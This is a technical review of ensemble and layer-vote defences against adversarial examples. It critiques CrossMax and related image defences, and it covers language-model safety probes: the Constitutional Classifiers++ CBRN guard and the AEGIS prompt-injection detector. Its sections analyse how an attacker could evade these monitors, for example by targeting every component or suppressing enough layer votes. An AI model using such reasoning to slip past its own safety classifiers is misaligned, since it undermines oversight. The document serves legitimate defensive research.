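The Borda count also gives only limited protection. It prevents a layer from dominating the others through extreme confidence, since no voter can give a class more than 999 points. But with 1,000 classes, a voter can still do a lot of damage by ranking the correct class very low. Suppose that eight of the ten voters rank the correct class first and the attacker's class 30th, while the two fooled voters rank the attacker's class first and the correct class 500th. The correct class gets $8 \times 999 + 2 \times 500 = 8992$ points and the attacker's class gets $2 \times 999 + 8 \times 970 = 9758$. The attacker's class wins with only two first-place votes, whereas a simple majority vote would have chosen the correct class.

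### Detecting the attack first

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, use the disagreement between layers both as a warning and as a way to recover the class. For every block of a trained CIFAR-10 network they compute the average features of each class, called the class centre. A new image passes through the network, and at each block they measure the cosine similarity between its features and each of the ten centres:

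$$s_c^l = \frac{f_l(x)\cdot \mu_c^l}{\|f_l(x)\|\,\|\mu_c^l\|}$$

An ordinary image should stay close to the centre of one class through all the layers. An attacked image starts near its true class and ends near a wrong one, so its similarity to any single class, added up over the layers, should be lower. If the highest total falls below a threshold, the method treats the image as attacked and classifies it by a vote among blocks 2, 3 and 4, each voting for the class with the nearest centre. Otherwise, it uses the network's ordinary output.

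The attack was AutoPGD, the version of PGD that AutoAttack uses, with 20 steps at 8/255. The method detected 80.3% of the attacked images for a ResNet-20, and Sun and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 82.8% for a ResNet-18.

| | ResNet-20, unaltered | ResNet-20, attacked | ResNet-18, unaltered | ResNet-18, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92.0% | 4.9% | 92.2% | 4.9% |
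| Detection, then a vote of three blocks | 82.8% | 44.2% | 80.0% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial training | 77.6% | 52.9% | 78.5% | 50.7% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks have an inherent robustness that others have overlooked. Their results do not support so strong a conclusion, because their attack targeted only the final output and they report no attack on the detector or the vote. An attacker who knows the method could work directly on the cosine similarities, which are smooth functions of the pixels, and try to keep the image close to one wrong class in every block the defence uses. The combined detectors studied by He, Wei and colleagues failed when the attack took every component into account. Sun and colleagues' attack also seems rather weak even against the final output, since it left the undefended networks with 4.9% accuracy, whereas stronger attacks usually reduce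 the accuracy of such networks to zero.

The tuning is also a problem. They chose the threshold by how well it separated unaltered from attacked images, and the voting blocks by their accuracy on attacked images. They appear to have used the same test images on which they report results. If so, 44% and 46% are somewhat optimistic even for this one attack, and the claim that the method uses no prior information about attacks is wrong.

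The vote gives all blocks equal weight, and on the most natural reading of the rule, a tie goes to the latest block. With only two voters, every disagreement is a tie, so blocks 2 and 4 should score the same as blocks 3 and 4, because block 4 decides the result in both pairs. For the ResNet-20, however, the reported scores differ without explanation, at 36.3% for blocks 2 and 4 and 43.0% for blocks 3 and 4.

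Taken at face value, the results show that a defence loses a lot of accuracy by relying on middle blocks. The vote correctly classified only about half of the attacked images that the ResNet-20's detector caught (between 49% and 55%, depending on how many of the missed images the ordinary output got right). False alarms send some unaltered images to the same vote, which explains why clean accuracy drops by nine points for one network and twelve for the other.

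### Probes in language models

A linear probe can make predictions from the activations of a language model's layers in much the same way. The probe usually estimates whether a conversation is harmful or a document contains an attack, while the model itself produces text. Attackers choose words, so there is no L∞ bound, and they normally cannot see the model's weights.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe such a guard for Anthropic's Claude models, intended to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe computes a probability of harm at every token (a word or part of a word):

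$$p_t = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(W^\top \psi_t + b\big), \qquad \psi_t = \big[\phi_t^{(\ell_1)};\ \phi_t^{(\ell_2)};\ \dots\big]$$

where $\phi_t^{(\ell)}$ is the activation of layer $\ell$ and the brackets join several layers into one long list. During training, a moving average over several tokens keeps one odd token from making the whole exchange look harmful. The training loss also puts more weight on the tokens that matter most for the judgement, so that the probe can rate the harmless beginning of an exchange as harmless even if the exchange later turns harmful. Since the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe costs almost nothing.

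This probe computes $W^\top\psi_t$, the sum of one linear score per layer, rather than taking a vote among the layers. As with an average of logits, nothing limits how much a single layer can change the total.

The ensemble in this system combines a probe on the guarded model's own activations with a separate language model fine-tuned as a classifier. The two process the same conversation but share no weights. Cunningham and colleagues report that they seem to pick up complementary signals and can be more robust together than either is alone. They also found the probes competitive with small fine-tuned classifiers. This evidence comes from a fixed collection of past attacks, so it measures how often both members miss the same known attacks. As with images, it provides little evidence of how the ensemble would perform against an attacker who targets both members at once.

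In the finished system, the ensemble is the second of two stages. A probe screens all traffic, and the ensemble examines only what the probe flags, which saves a great deal of computation. Unlike a vote, the system blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it, so a harmful exchange gets through if either stage misses it. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, which is practical because its false alarms only lead to a second check. An earlier version of the cascade, without probes, sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

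The complete system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation, and used less than a fortieth of the compute needed to run one large classifier on everything. In more than 1,700 hours of trying to break it, human testers found no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. It was the most robust system the team had tested, measured by the rate at which testers found failures. An earlier design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts, and the cascade without probes had five in 569,000.

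This is a better test than any the image defences in this section faced in that people who could see the system's responses kept adapting to them. It is also easier to pass, because the testers had no access to weights or gradients. The test covers the complete system, which differs from the earlier ones in several ways, so one cannot credit the system's record to the combination of probe and classifier in particular.

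### A vote among the layers of a language model

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, do let layers vote. Their detector, AEGIS, looks for *indirect prompt injection*, which means instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email for a language model to read. At each of several layers it projects the activation $h^{(l)}$ onto one direction,

$$w_l \propto \Sigma_I^{-1}(\mu_I - \mu_K)$$

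where $\mu_I$ and $\mu_K$ are the average activations for instructions and for ordinary information, and $\Sigma_I$ is the covariance of the instructions. The inverse plays down directions in which instructions vary among themselves, for instance between "summarise this" and a curt equivalent. The layer votes for an alarm if the score $S_l = \langle h^{(l)}, w_l\rangle$ reaches a threshold $b_l$, set so that only a small share of harmless texts exceed it. AEGIS raises the alarm if at least $\Gamma$ layers vote for it.

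On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, AEGIS was about 98.5% accurate against each of eight published attacks and missed at most 0.2% of the attack examples. Chen and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as 0.29% in their text and 2.9% in their results table. Only the second figure fits an accuracy of 98.5% on a balanced test. They also used examples from two of the eight attacks in fitting the detector. The attacks ran with their published settings, and none was designed to evade AEGIS.

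As in the image networks, the middle layers did best, and the share of missed attacks rose in the deeper layers. Some single layers were highly accurate on their own, and the vote mainly evened out their fluctuations.

Chen and colleagues offer two pieces of theory. The first concerns ordinary false alarms. If each layer wrongly votes for an alarm on at most a share $\beta$ of harmless texts, and the $n$ layers err independently, the chance of a false alarm overall is at most

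$$\exp\left(-2n\left(\frac{\Gamma}{n}-\beta\right)^2\right)$$

With seven layers, a majority of four and $\beta = 10\%$, the bound is 4.5%. The exact probability is under 0.3% if the layers err independently, and 10% if they always err together. The layers of one model build on each other's output, so the true probability is probably between these two values, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is optimistic.

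### Do the layers' robustness radii share a scale?

The second piece of theory concerns an attacker, and amounts to a claim about how much robustness a vote among layers provides. Take a harmless text and imagine that someone can add a vector $\delta$ directly to a layer's activations. If $w_l$ has length 1, the shortest vector that makes layer $l$ vote for an alarm has length

$$R_l = b_l - S_l$$

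This is the layer's *robustness radius*. Chen and colleagues state that the radius of the whole ensemble is exactly $R_{(\Gamma)}$, the $\Gamma$-th smallest of the layers' radii. With radii of 1, 4 and 6 and a requirement of two votes, the ensemble's radius would be 4. A single fragile layer would then not make the ensemble fragile, because the attacker must also overcome the next layer.

Whether this is correct depends on what $\delta$ is. If the attacker can add a different vector at each layer, all with the same maximum length, the statement holds: a length of 4 is just enough to flip the first two layers. If the same vector has to work at every layer, $R_{(\Gamma)}$ is only a lower limit. No vector shorter than 4 can flip two layers, but a vector of length 4 may not manage it either, since the layers' directions differ. For two layers with equal radii $R$ and a cosine of $c$ between their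 directions, the shortest vector that flips both has length

$$R\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+c}}$$

That is $R$ if the directions coincide and $1.41R$ if they are perpendicular. If they are opposite, no vector works. "Exactly" is therefore wrong here, although the error is conservative.

But a real attacker changes the text, and one change of text produces a different shift at every layer. The statement therefore lacks a single length to compare with all the radii, because there is no basis for treating a shift of length 4 at layer 18 as equivalent to a shift of length 4 at layer 27. For example, multiplying one layer's activations by ten before scoring them, and raising that layer's threshold tenfold, leaves AEGIS's decisions unchanged. Yet that layer's radius becomes ten times as large, and the ensemble's radius may change too.

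Comparing the layers requires knowing how strongly each responds to a change in the input. Suppose an input change can move the score at layer $l$ by at most $G_l$ per unit of size. The layer's prediction can then flip only if the size of the change is at least $R_l/G_l$.

| Layer | Radius $R_l$ | Response $G_l$ | Input change needed, $R_l/G_l$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
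| C | 6 | 12 | 0.5 |

Layer C has the largest radius, but it takes the smallest input change to flip. The ensemble's guarantee is the second-smallest value in the last column, which is 1. The guarantee is still an order statistic, but it has to be taken over $R_l/G_l$. Networks tend to amplify changes with depth, so $G_l$ may well differ a lot between layers.

A second version of AEGIS divides each layer's score by its standard deviation on harmless texts, which removes the effect of the layer's arbitrary scale. It still compares each shift with ordinary variation between texts, which may differ from the shift that a deliberate change of wording can cause. Text also changes in discrete steps, and replacing one word can move the activations a long way, so even correct values of $R_l/G_l$ would be awkward to turn into a guarantee.

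The proposition also addresses the less worrying error, since it bounds how hard it is to make a harmless text trigger a false alarm, whereas the attacker in Chen and colleagues' threat model wants a harmful text to go undetected. The same reasoning covers that case, but the count differs. An injection escapes when fewer than $\Gamma$ of the $n$ layers vote for an alarm, so at least $n-\Gamma+1$ layers must not vote for one. With seven layers and four votes required, the attacker must suppress four votes to hide an injection or trigger four to cause a false alarm. If only two votes are required, the attacker must suppress six to hide an injection but trigger only two to cause a false alarm.

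## Rules for combining the predictions

AEGIS only has to decide whether to raise an alarm, so it can count votes. An image classifier with several members needs a rule for turning a table of logits, with one row per member and one column per class, into one prediction. Here $z_{m,c}$ is the logit that member $m$ gives class $c$, and $M$ is the number of members.

### Means, votes and ranks

The *mean of logits* scores each class by $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m z_{m,c}$. The *mean of probabilities* applies the softmax function to each member's logits and averages the results, as deep ensembles do. A *majority vote* picks the class that the largest number of members rank first. The *median* takes the middle of the $M$ logits for each class. The *k-th highest score* takes the $k$-th highest of those logits, so $k=1$ gives the maximum and, with three members, $k=2$ gives the median.

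Suppose an ensemble of three members must classify a photograph of a dog as dog, cat or car. Two members give the logits (5, 3, 1) and (4, 3, 0), and an attacker has pushed the third member's logits to (0, 1, 20).

| Rule | Dog | Cat | Car | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of logits | 3 | 2.33 | 7 | Car |
| Mean of probabilities | 53% | 13% | 34% | Dog |
| Majority vote | 2 | 0 | 1 | Dog |
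| Highest score ($k=1$) | 5 | 3 | 20 | Car |
| Median ($k=2$) | 4 | 3 | 1 | Dog |
| Lowest score ($k=3$) | 0 | 1 | 0 | Cat |

The mean logit is highest for "car", although two of the three members rank it last. The attacker used a logit of 20, but anything above 8 would have been enough, because the logits for "dog" add up to 9 and the two unattacked members contribute a total of 1 to "car".

Averaging probabilities limits what one member can contribute to a class's average to $1/M$, which keeps the prediction correct here. But if the other members were less sure, and each gave "dog" 60% and "car" 30%, the averages would be 40% for "dog" and 53% for "car", and the attacked member would again decide the result.

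When the ensemble uses the k-th highest score for each class, an attacker who can set some members' logits at will needs $k$ members to raise a wrong class's score, or $M-k+1$ members to lower the correct class's. The smaller of these numbers is largest for the median, which is why the highest and lowest scores both choose the wrong class in the table. The lowest score picks "cat", which no member predicts.

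The means are popular for good reasons, which have to do with ordinary data. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, treat both as cases of one formula, a power mean of the members' probabilities with exponent $r$. Setting $r=1$ gives the mean of probabilities. Setting $r=0$ gives their geometric mean, which, after rescaling, is the same as averaging logits:

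$$p_c \propto \prod_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,c}^{1/M}$$

They prove that for any $r$ from 0 to 1, the log-probability the ensemble assigns to the correct answer is at least the average of its members' log-probabilities for that answer, on every input. They construct counterexamples for $r$ outside that range.

The guarantee still holds under attack, but it is too weak to be of much use. Because of the product form, one member can almost rule out a class by giving it a tiny probability. In the example, the attacked member gives "dog" a probability of about two in a billion, which lowers the average that the theorem compares the ensemble with. The theorem then guarantees only that "dog" gets a probability of at least 0.1%. The mean of logits gives it 1.8%, which is above that bound, but the prediction is still wrong.

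When there is no attack, averaging logits can be more accurate than averaging probabilities. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) compares the two on CREMA-D, a set of recordings of actors expressing emotions, using ensembles of two to eight members that each handle one type of input. Averaging logits was the most accurate at every size, and averaging raw probabilities was the least. Averaging calibrated probabilities, computed after dividing the logits for each type of input by a constant chosen on validation data, fell in between. Averaging logits lets a very confident member dominate. An attacker exploits this, but it presumably helps on ordinary data because a very confident member is usually right there.

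Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, found the problem in real networks. They summed the logits of three CIFAR-10 networks, adversarially trained with TRADES, MART and Mądry and colleagues' original method, and attacked the sum at 8/255. The ensemble's accuracy was 51.9%, lower than the 54.9% of the MART network alone. On the images made to fool the sum, the TRADES and MART networks were still right 65.5% and 66.8% of the time, but the third network was right only 48.8% of the time, and its logits evidently pulled the sum towards wrong answers. A majority vote of the same three networks reached 57.4%.

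A vote has no gradient, so the reliability of that last figure depends on the strength of the substitute attack. At each step, the strongest one that Devvrit and colleagues found targets only one of the members that still predict the correct class, the one that gives that class the lowest probability, and takes a small step against it.

Yu and colleagues found almost the reverse for ensembles trained for diversity, where voting was usually the least robust rule. The two results may not conflict, because one of Devvrit and colleagues' networks was clearly weaker than the others, and voting limits the damage from a weak member. When they chose from five defences within 0.7 points of each other, the gap between voting and summing shrank. The best summed ensemble they tested reached 57.9% and the best vote 59.2%.

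### CrossMax step by step

Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed CrossMax to prevent any single member or class from dominating. It applies two subtractions to the scores, then takes the median or k-th highest score.

*Step A* subtracts each member's highest logit from all of that member's logits. Every member's favourite class then has a score of 0 and its other classes are negative:

| | Dog | Cat | Car |
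|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Member 2 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Member 3 (attacked) | −20 | −19 | 0 |

Step A removes an arbitrary offset from each member's logits. Adding 10 to all of a member's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged, but it can change the median across members. Suppose three members give the classes dog and cat logits of (1, 0), (11, 10) and (0, 5). Two of the three give dog the higher logit, yet the median is 1 for dog and 5 for cat. After step A, the medians are 0 for dog and −1 for cat, so the ensemble predicts dog.

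*Step B* subtracts from each class the highest score that any member now gives it. In the three-class example those scores are 0, −1 and 0, so only the "cat" column changes:

| | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Member 3 (attacked) | −20 | −18 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | −1 | −4 |

The prediction is "dog", and it would stay "dog" if the attacker raised the third member's car logit from 20 to 200. A plain median also picks "dog" here, so this example doesn't show that CrossMax is better than a median. The last step couldn't use $k=1$, because step B sets the highest score of every class to 0 and all the classes would tie.

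Fort and Lakshminarayanan use the median for members of equal quality. For the layers of one network they use the $k$-th highest score, because the early layers are less accurate. With a small $k$, a class can win when a few layers support it strongly, even if many weak layers do not. Their text gives $k=3$, and Zhang and colleagues report that the released code does too. One of their ablations uses $k=2$, as does the reproduction on Hugging Face, whose description gives the difference between $k=2$ and $k=3$ as about 1–2%.

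### What CrossMax rewards

The whole procedure fits in one formula. Let $g_{m,c} = z_{m,c} - \max_{c'} z_{m,c'}$ be the gap between class $c$ and member $m$'s favourite class, which is what step A computes. Sort the gaps for class $c$ from highest to lowest. The CrossMax score is then

$$Y_c = g_{(k),c} - g_{(1),c}$$

CrossMax scores a class by how far the k-th most favourable member falls below the most favourable one. The paper does not give this formula, but it follows from the published algorithm and has some consequences that are hard to see from the algorithm's steps.

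If more than half of the members favour the same class, that class's median gap and highest gap are both 0, so it gets the highest possible score, 0. CrossMax with the median as its last step therefore chooses the same class as a majority vote in such cases, apart from exact ties in score.

Without a majority it can behave strangely. Suppose that the members' gaps, after step A, are as follows:

| | Dog | Cat | Car | Frog |
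|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0 | −2 | −3 | −8 |
| Member 2 | −1 | 0 | −4 | −8 |
| Member 3 | −2 | −3 | 0 | −8 |
| CrossMax score ($k=2$) | −1 | −2 | −3 | 0 |

Every member ranks "frog" last by a wide margin, but it wins because the members agree perfectly about how unlikely it is. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe step B as encouraging a class to win "via a consistent performance over many predictors", but the step also favours a class that every predictor consistently rejects.

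Small values of $k$ cause a different problem. Any class that at least $k$ members favour scores exactly 0, so classes can tie. With $k=3$, "car" and "dog" tie if three layers favour "car" and all the others favour "dog". The algorithm doesn't specify how to break ties, and common software would return whichever class comes first in the list, so an attacker might need to fool only three layers. If ties went to the correct class instead, an attacker facing 54 layers would have to stop 52 of them from favouring it.

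If all 54 layers of a ResNet152 took part, such ties should be common even on unaltered images, because the early probes are often wrong. The self-ensemble's clean accuracy of 87% suggests that they are uncommon, so the code may combine only some of the layers. That would be consistent with the description by Zhang and colleagues, in which the rule combines "a set of layers".

### The analogy with an auction

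Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea of using the second-highest or k-th highest score from the *Vickrey auction*, a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Since the winner's own bid does not affect the price, nobody gains by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them. Similarly, if a class's score is the second-highest logit that the ensemble members give it, the member with the highest logit cannot raise that score by increasing its own logit.

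The analogy does not go much further. A bidder who exaggerates in an auction still wins the item, but is deterred by the risk of paying more than it is worth, whereas a member of an ensemble has no interests and nothing to pay. More importantly, the honest-bidding result for second-price auctions assumes that bidders act separately and does not cover collusion. An attacker who changes the pixels affects all the members at once, which is much more like collusion.

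The paper also describes how, as the attacker raises the k-th highest score for a class, a different member may take that place, so the member under attack keeps changing. This may well slow a gradient-based search for adversarial examples, but it does not make them rarer or further from the original input.

### The test on ten networks

The ten ResNet18s are the cleanest test of CrossMax because they have no layer probes and, as far as the paper describes them, no multi-resolution input. Their robust accuracy at 8/255 was about 0% when their predictions were combined by a mean or median. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked each ensemble with the first two attacks in AutoAttack, both versions of PGD, at increasing L∞ sizes. They compared the individual networks, the mean of logits, the median, and CrossMax with a median as its last step.

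CrossMax's accuracy under attack stayed above zero even at 10/255. The paper is inconsistent about its gain over standard ensembling. In the graph's caption, CrossMax is 17 times as robust on CIFAR-10 at 6/255, and 12 times on CIFAR-100, but in the text the 17-fold gain is at 8/255.

Either way, the 17-fold gain sounds larger than it is because the baseline was near zero. In the ablation described below, CrossMax had a robust accuracy of 22% at 4/255. Robust accuracy should not rise when the attacker is allowed larger changes, so it was probably no more than 22% at 6/255 or 8/255, which would put the baseline at about 1.3% at most. If the test used 128 images, as the paper's quick evaluations did, the gain could be from one correctly classified image to 17. That would still be a real difference in the measured score, but the score would be far below those of the multi-resolution models.

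### Which steps matter

An *ablation* removes parts of a method to see which ones are necessary. Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran two, trying every combination and order of the two subtractions. One, at 4/255, appears to use the ten ResNet18s. The other uses a multi-resolution self-ensemble for CIFAR-100 with light adversarial training, and also replaces the second-highest score with a mean.

| Subtractions | Ten ResNet18s, 4/255 | Self-ensemble, second-highest score | Self-ensemble, mean |
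|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 46.88% | 40.62% |
| A | 4% | 46.88% | 48.44% |
| B | 0% | 1.56% | 0.00% |
| A, then B | 22% | 57.81% | 39.06% |
| B, then A | 0% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The full method, A then B, does best in both ablations, as long as the last step is not a mean.

The zeros for B alone and for B before A probably reflect a general fault in these rules rather than a particular weakness to attack. Without step A first, step B removes the differences between the classes' logits, so the last step ranks the classes by how closely the members agree on them. On the dog photograph, both versions pick "cat". They can go wrong even without an attack. If three members give (5, 3, 1), (4, 3, 0) and (6, 3, 1), all rank "dog" first, but step B followed by a median makes "dog" the lowest-scoring class. Step A prevents this by first setting the top logit to 0.

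The jump from 4% with step A alone to 22% with both steps is more puzzling. Suppose that these versions ended with a median, as in the main test on the ten networks. The median after step A alone also picks any class that more than half of the networks predict, so the two versions can give different predictions only when there is no such class. An attack that makes six of the ten networks predict the same wrong class therefore defeats both versions.

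That leaves two explanations for the extra 18 points. The attacks on the step A version may often have produced images that split the networks' predictions, and step B may have recovered the correct class from them. But when predictions are split, CrossMax favours whatever the members agree on, and it is not obvious why this would so often be the correct class. Alternatively, step B may have made the attacks' search less effective. Testing the full version on the images that fooled the step A version would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

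The column for the mean shows how noisy these results are. Step A subtracts the same number from all of a member's logits. This shifts the mean for every class by the same amount, so it cannot change the prediction or the cross-entropy loss that an attacker follows. The first two rows should therefore be equal, but they are 40.62% and 48.44%, probably because of the random noise in the model's input and the small sample. Every figure in the two self-ensemble columns corresponds to a whole number of images out of 64, so the sample may have been 64 images, or the 128 used in the paper's other quick tests. Differences of less than about eight points in these columns mean little.

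### Does the ablation count against gradient masking?

Replacing the last step of CrossMax, which takes the second-highest score, with an ordinary mean reduced robustness from 57.81% to 39.06%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan argue that the loss would have been critical if CrossMax had only seemed robust because it masked gradients. They therefore conclude that the algorithm is "very likely not accidentally masking gradients".

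Using the mean instead of the second-highest score lowered measured robustness from 57.81% by 19 points, or about a third. Each version was tested with an attack on that particular version, so comparing the two results cannot show whether the second-highest score makes the ensemble harder to fool or only makes adversarial examples harder for the attack to find. If it makes the attack less effective, the 57.81% is too high, even though the mean also achieved a respectable result.

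The accuracy that remained under the mean may also have other sources. This self-ensemble had some adversarial training, which generally produces real robustness, whereas the models behind the 72% and 48% results had none. Its input also had the random noise and shifts under either combining rule. If these interfere with gradients, they inflate both scores.

The 57.81% also looks odd because it is so close to the accuracy without an attack. In the paper's main tests, a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble with light adversarial training classified 58.93% of unaltered images correctly. The samples differ and the noise is large, but such a small drop may mean that the attack was weak.

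Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran their main attacks through CrossMax itself. The two PGD attacks on the ten ResNet18s targeted the complete ensemble. The final tests of the multi-resolution models used AutoAttack's version for randomised classifiers, which runs PGD with the cross-entropy loss and then with the DLR loss. During development they also used AutoAttack's standard suite of four attacks, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack. These are much better tests than the transfer attacks on REGroup. But the PGD attacks relied on gradients computed through CrossMax, and its formula shows how those gradients can be misleading.

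Suppose the attacker in the dog photograph example now wants "cat" to win. The score for "dog" stays at 0 as long as two members favour it, so it has no gradient. The score for "cat" is the difference between the two highest gaps, which are −2 for member 1 and −1 for member 2. Member 2 is the closest to switching to "cat", but raising its cat logit by 0.5 lowers the ensemble's score for "cat" from −1 to −1.5, because the difference between the gaps grows. An attack that follows the gradient instead brings the two gaps together until "cat" scores 0, level with "dog", while both members still predict "dog". This is a peak, so any small step that separates the gaps again lowers the score. A larger step could make both members predict "cat", but the gradient doesn't point towards it.

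A toy example with three members cannot show how often this happens in a real network. Zhang and colleagues tested it directly on the self-ensemble that they had trained from the released code. They attacked a version of the model that uses a plain mean, then showed the resulting images to the version with CrossMax. These images fooled CrossMax more often than images from the same kind of attack run through CrossMax itself.

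## Reported robustness of the four kinds of ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured the robustness of their ensembles mainly with AutoAttack. Later attacks by Zhang and colleagues showed that the reported scores for the self-ensemble are far too high. Nobody has published similar attacks on the checkpoint ensemble or the three combined self-ensembles. The scores for these may also be too high, since both use the same noisy input and combining rule as the self-ensemble.

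### Layers without the multi-resolution input

The test on ordinary images best isolates the effect of the layers. CrossMax kept some robust accuracy at 5/255, while the last layer alone and the mean over layers lost theirs near 3/255. Fort and Lakshminarayanan call this "an early indication" that a self-ensemble can turn the differences between layers into a defence against white-box attacks. The evidence is weak because averaging all the other layers with the last one gained nothing. The improvement appeared only with CrossMax, which can also mislead attacks that follow its gradients.

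CrossMax also added little robustness to the ten fine-tuned ResNet18s at 8/255. Every high score at that bound comes from a model with the multi-resolution input.

### Scores with the multi-resolution input

The scores below come from the final AutoAttack tests at 8/255. Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran these tests with the default settings and did not tune their models against them. The first row is for a single network with no ensemble.

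| Model | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multi-resolution network | 89.17% | 41.44% | 65.70% | 25.00% |
| Self-ensemble | 87.14% | 53.12% | 65.71% | 46.29% |
| Three checkpoints | 91.06% | 67.97% | 66.63% | 47.66% |
| Three self-ensembles | 90.20% | 71.88% | 67.71% | 48.16% |
| *With light adversarial training:* | | | | |
| One multi-resolution network | 87.19% | 46.88% | 62.72% | 37.50% |
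| Self-ensemble | 84.58% | 67.94% | 58.93% | 47.85% |
| Three self-ensembles | 87.00% | 78.13% | 61.17% | 51.28% |

The two decimal places overstate the precision of these results, because most of the tests used only 128 images, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points. The CIFAR-100 tests of self-ensembles used 512 images, which gives a standard error of a little over two points.

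On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of three checkpoints scored 15 points higher than an ensemble of one network's layers, a difference of 19 images out of 128. That is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On CIFAR-100 the two are level. An ensemble of three self-ensembles scored higher than the checkpoints by five images on CIFAR-10 and by half a point on CIFAR-100, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

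The true CIFAR-10 gap between layers and checkpoints may be smaller than the difference between the paper's scores of 53% and 68%. Before Zhang and colleagues adapted their attacks, their own self-ensemble scored 61.8% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, nearly nine points above the paper's figure for layers, and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. These are averages over ten runs, which varied by two to three points because of random noise in the model. With 100 test images, 61.8% is compatible with both of the paper's scores.

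Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe the CIFAR-10 result as a series of gains: about 40% from the multi-resolution input, another 10 points from the layers, and another 20 from combining three self-ensembles. However, the gain attributed to the layers depends on the order in which the components are added. In the table, starting from the single network, three checkpoints add 27 points without any intermediate predictions. That nearly matches the full result, so adding the layers afterwards gains little.

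Even the comparison between the three self-ensembles and the three checkpoints does not isolate the effect of the layers, because the self-ensembles come from separate training runs and the checkpoints come from one. An ensemble of three separately trained multi-resolution networks without layer probes would isolate it. If that ensemble scored about 72% on CIFAR-10, the layers would be contributing nothing there. The paper reports no such test, so it also gives no comparable score for ensembles of independent models.

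The paper's use of "3-ensemble" is ambiguous. The caption of the results table defines it as the final three epochs of a run, but a figure caption mentions a "3-ensemble of our multi-resolution models", which could mean three separate networks. The term probably refers to checkpoints in both places, because the text also describes combining close checkpoints from one run.

### Why three similar checkpoints might help so much

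Networks saved one epoch apart should have very similar weaknesses, so a gain of 27 points is surprising. One possible cause is the random noise and shifts that the model adds to its input. If each checkpoint draws its own, the ensemble classifies three noisy versions of the image while the single network classifies one, which could improve robustness even if the checkpoints were identical.

A rough calculation, the author's own, limits how much this could explain. Suppose that the network classifies a given attacked image correctly with probability $p$ on each draw of the noise, and that CrossMax acts like a majority vote over three independent draws. The probability of a correct result changes from $p$ to

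$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = p^2(3-2p)$$

The gain peaks at just under ten points, at $p \approx 0.79$, and the vote lowers accuracy when $p$ is below one half. Voting over noise therefore cannot account for a 27-point gain on the same attacked images. However, the attacks on the two models produced different images, and three draws of noise may also have made the attack's gradients less useful. Attacking an ensemble of one checkpoint run three times would separate these effects from those of any real diversity among checkpoints.

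### A small network trained from scratch

The ResNet18 that started from random weights scored 64.06% as a self-ensemble on CIFAR-10, 11 points above the ResNet152 self-ensemble, although its clean accuracy was only 76.94%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained it with *mixup*, which blends each training image $X$ with another image $X'$:

$$(1-p)X + pX', \qquad 0 \le p \le \tfrac12$$

They found that mixup increased robustness only in combination with the multi-resolution input. The pretrained networks did not need it.

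The paper gives no score for the same ResNet18 without its probes, so the score with them is little evidence of what combining layers adds. The sample may also be smaller than the 1,024 images stated in the results table, because all three scores listed for this model correspond to whole numbers of images out of 128. With 1,024 images, that would happen by chance about once in 500 times.

### Adding light adversarial training

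Fort and Lakshminarayanan also repeated the fine-tuning on attacked images only. They made these with the *fast gradient sign method*, a one-step relative of PGD that moves every colour value by the full amount at once:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big), \qquad \epsilon = 8/255$$

This costs far less than the many-step attacks in standard adversarial training, and they needed only a few epochs of it.

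The paper reports an additive benefit from adversarial training in all cases. On CIFAR-10, that fairly describes the self-ensemble, which gained 15 points and matched three ordinary checkpoints. The single network and the three self-ensembles gained five or six points. On CIFAR-100, the single network gained 12.5 points, but the self-ensemble gained only 1.6 and the three self-ensembles 3.1, both within sampling error. These two ensembles also lost between six and seven points of clean accuracy, so the trade-off looks poor for them. The paper gives no adversarially trained score for checkpoints.

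Fast adversarial training can produce substantial robustness without an ensemble. Three RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10 that focus on this kind of training have robust accuracies between 43% and 45%. The single multi-resolution network with light adversarial training is similar, at 47%. Robust accuracy rose further to 78% with the addition of intermediate-layer predictions and two more networks.

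### Two counts of robust accuracy

The results table also gives the accuracy left after each of the two attacks. In every row, the headline robust accuracy is higher than the accuracy left after the second attack. For the single network on CIFAR-10, the two figures are 41.44% and 21.88%.

This cannot happen with a deterministic model. AutoAttack keeps a running count of the images the model still classifies correctly, and the last count gives the robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues include a sample log for 50 images in their instructions for RobustBench. The model classifies 46 of them (92%) correctly before the attack. The first attack fools it on 19 of these, which leaves 54%, and the second fools it on one more, which leaves the reported robust accuracy of 52%.

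Fort and Lakshminarayanan define their headline figure differently, as the accuracy when the network classifies the attacked images a second time. The network adds new noise every time, so an image it misclassified once may be classified correctly the next time. This second classification most likely causes the gap between the columns, though the paper does not explain it.
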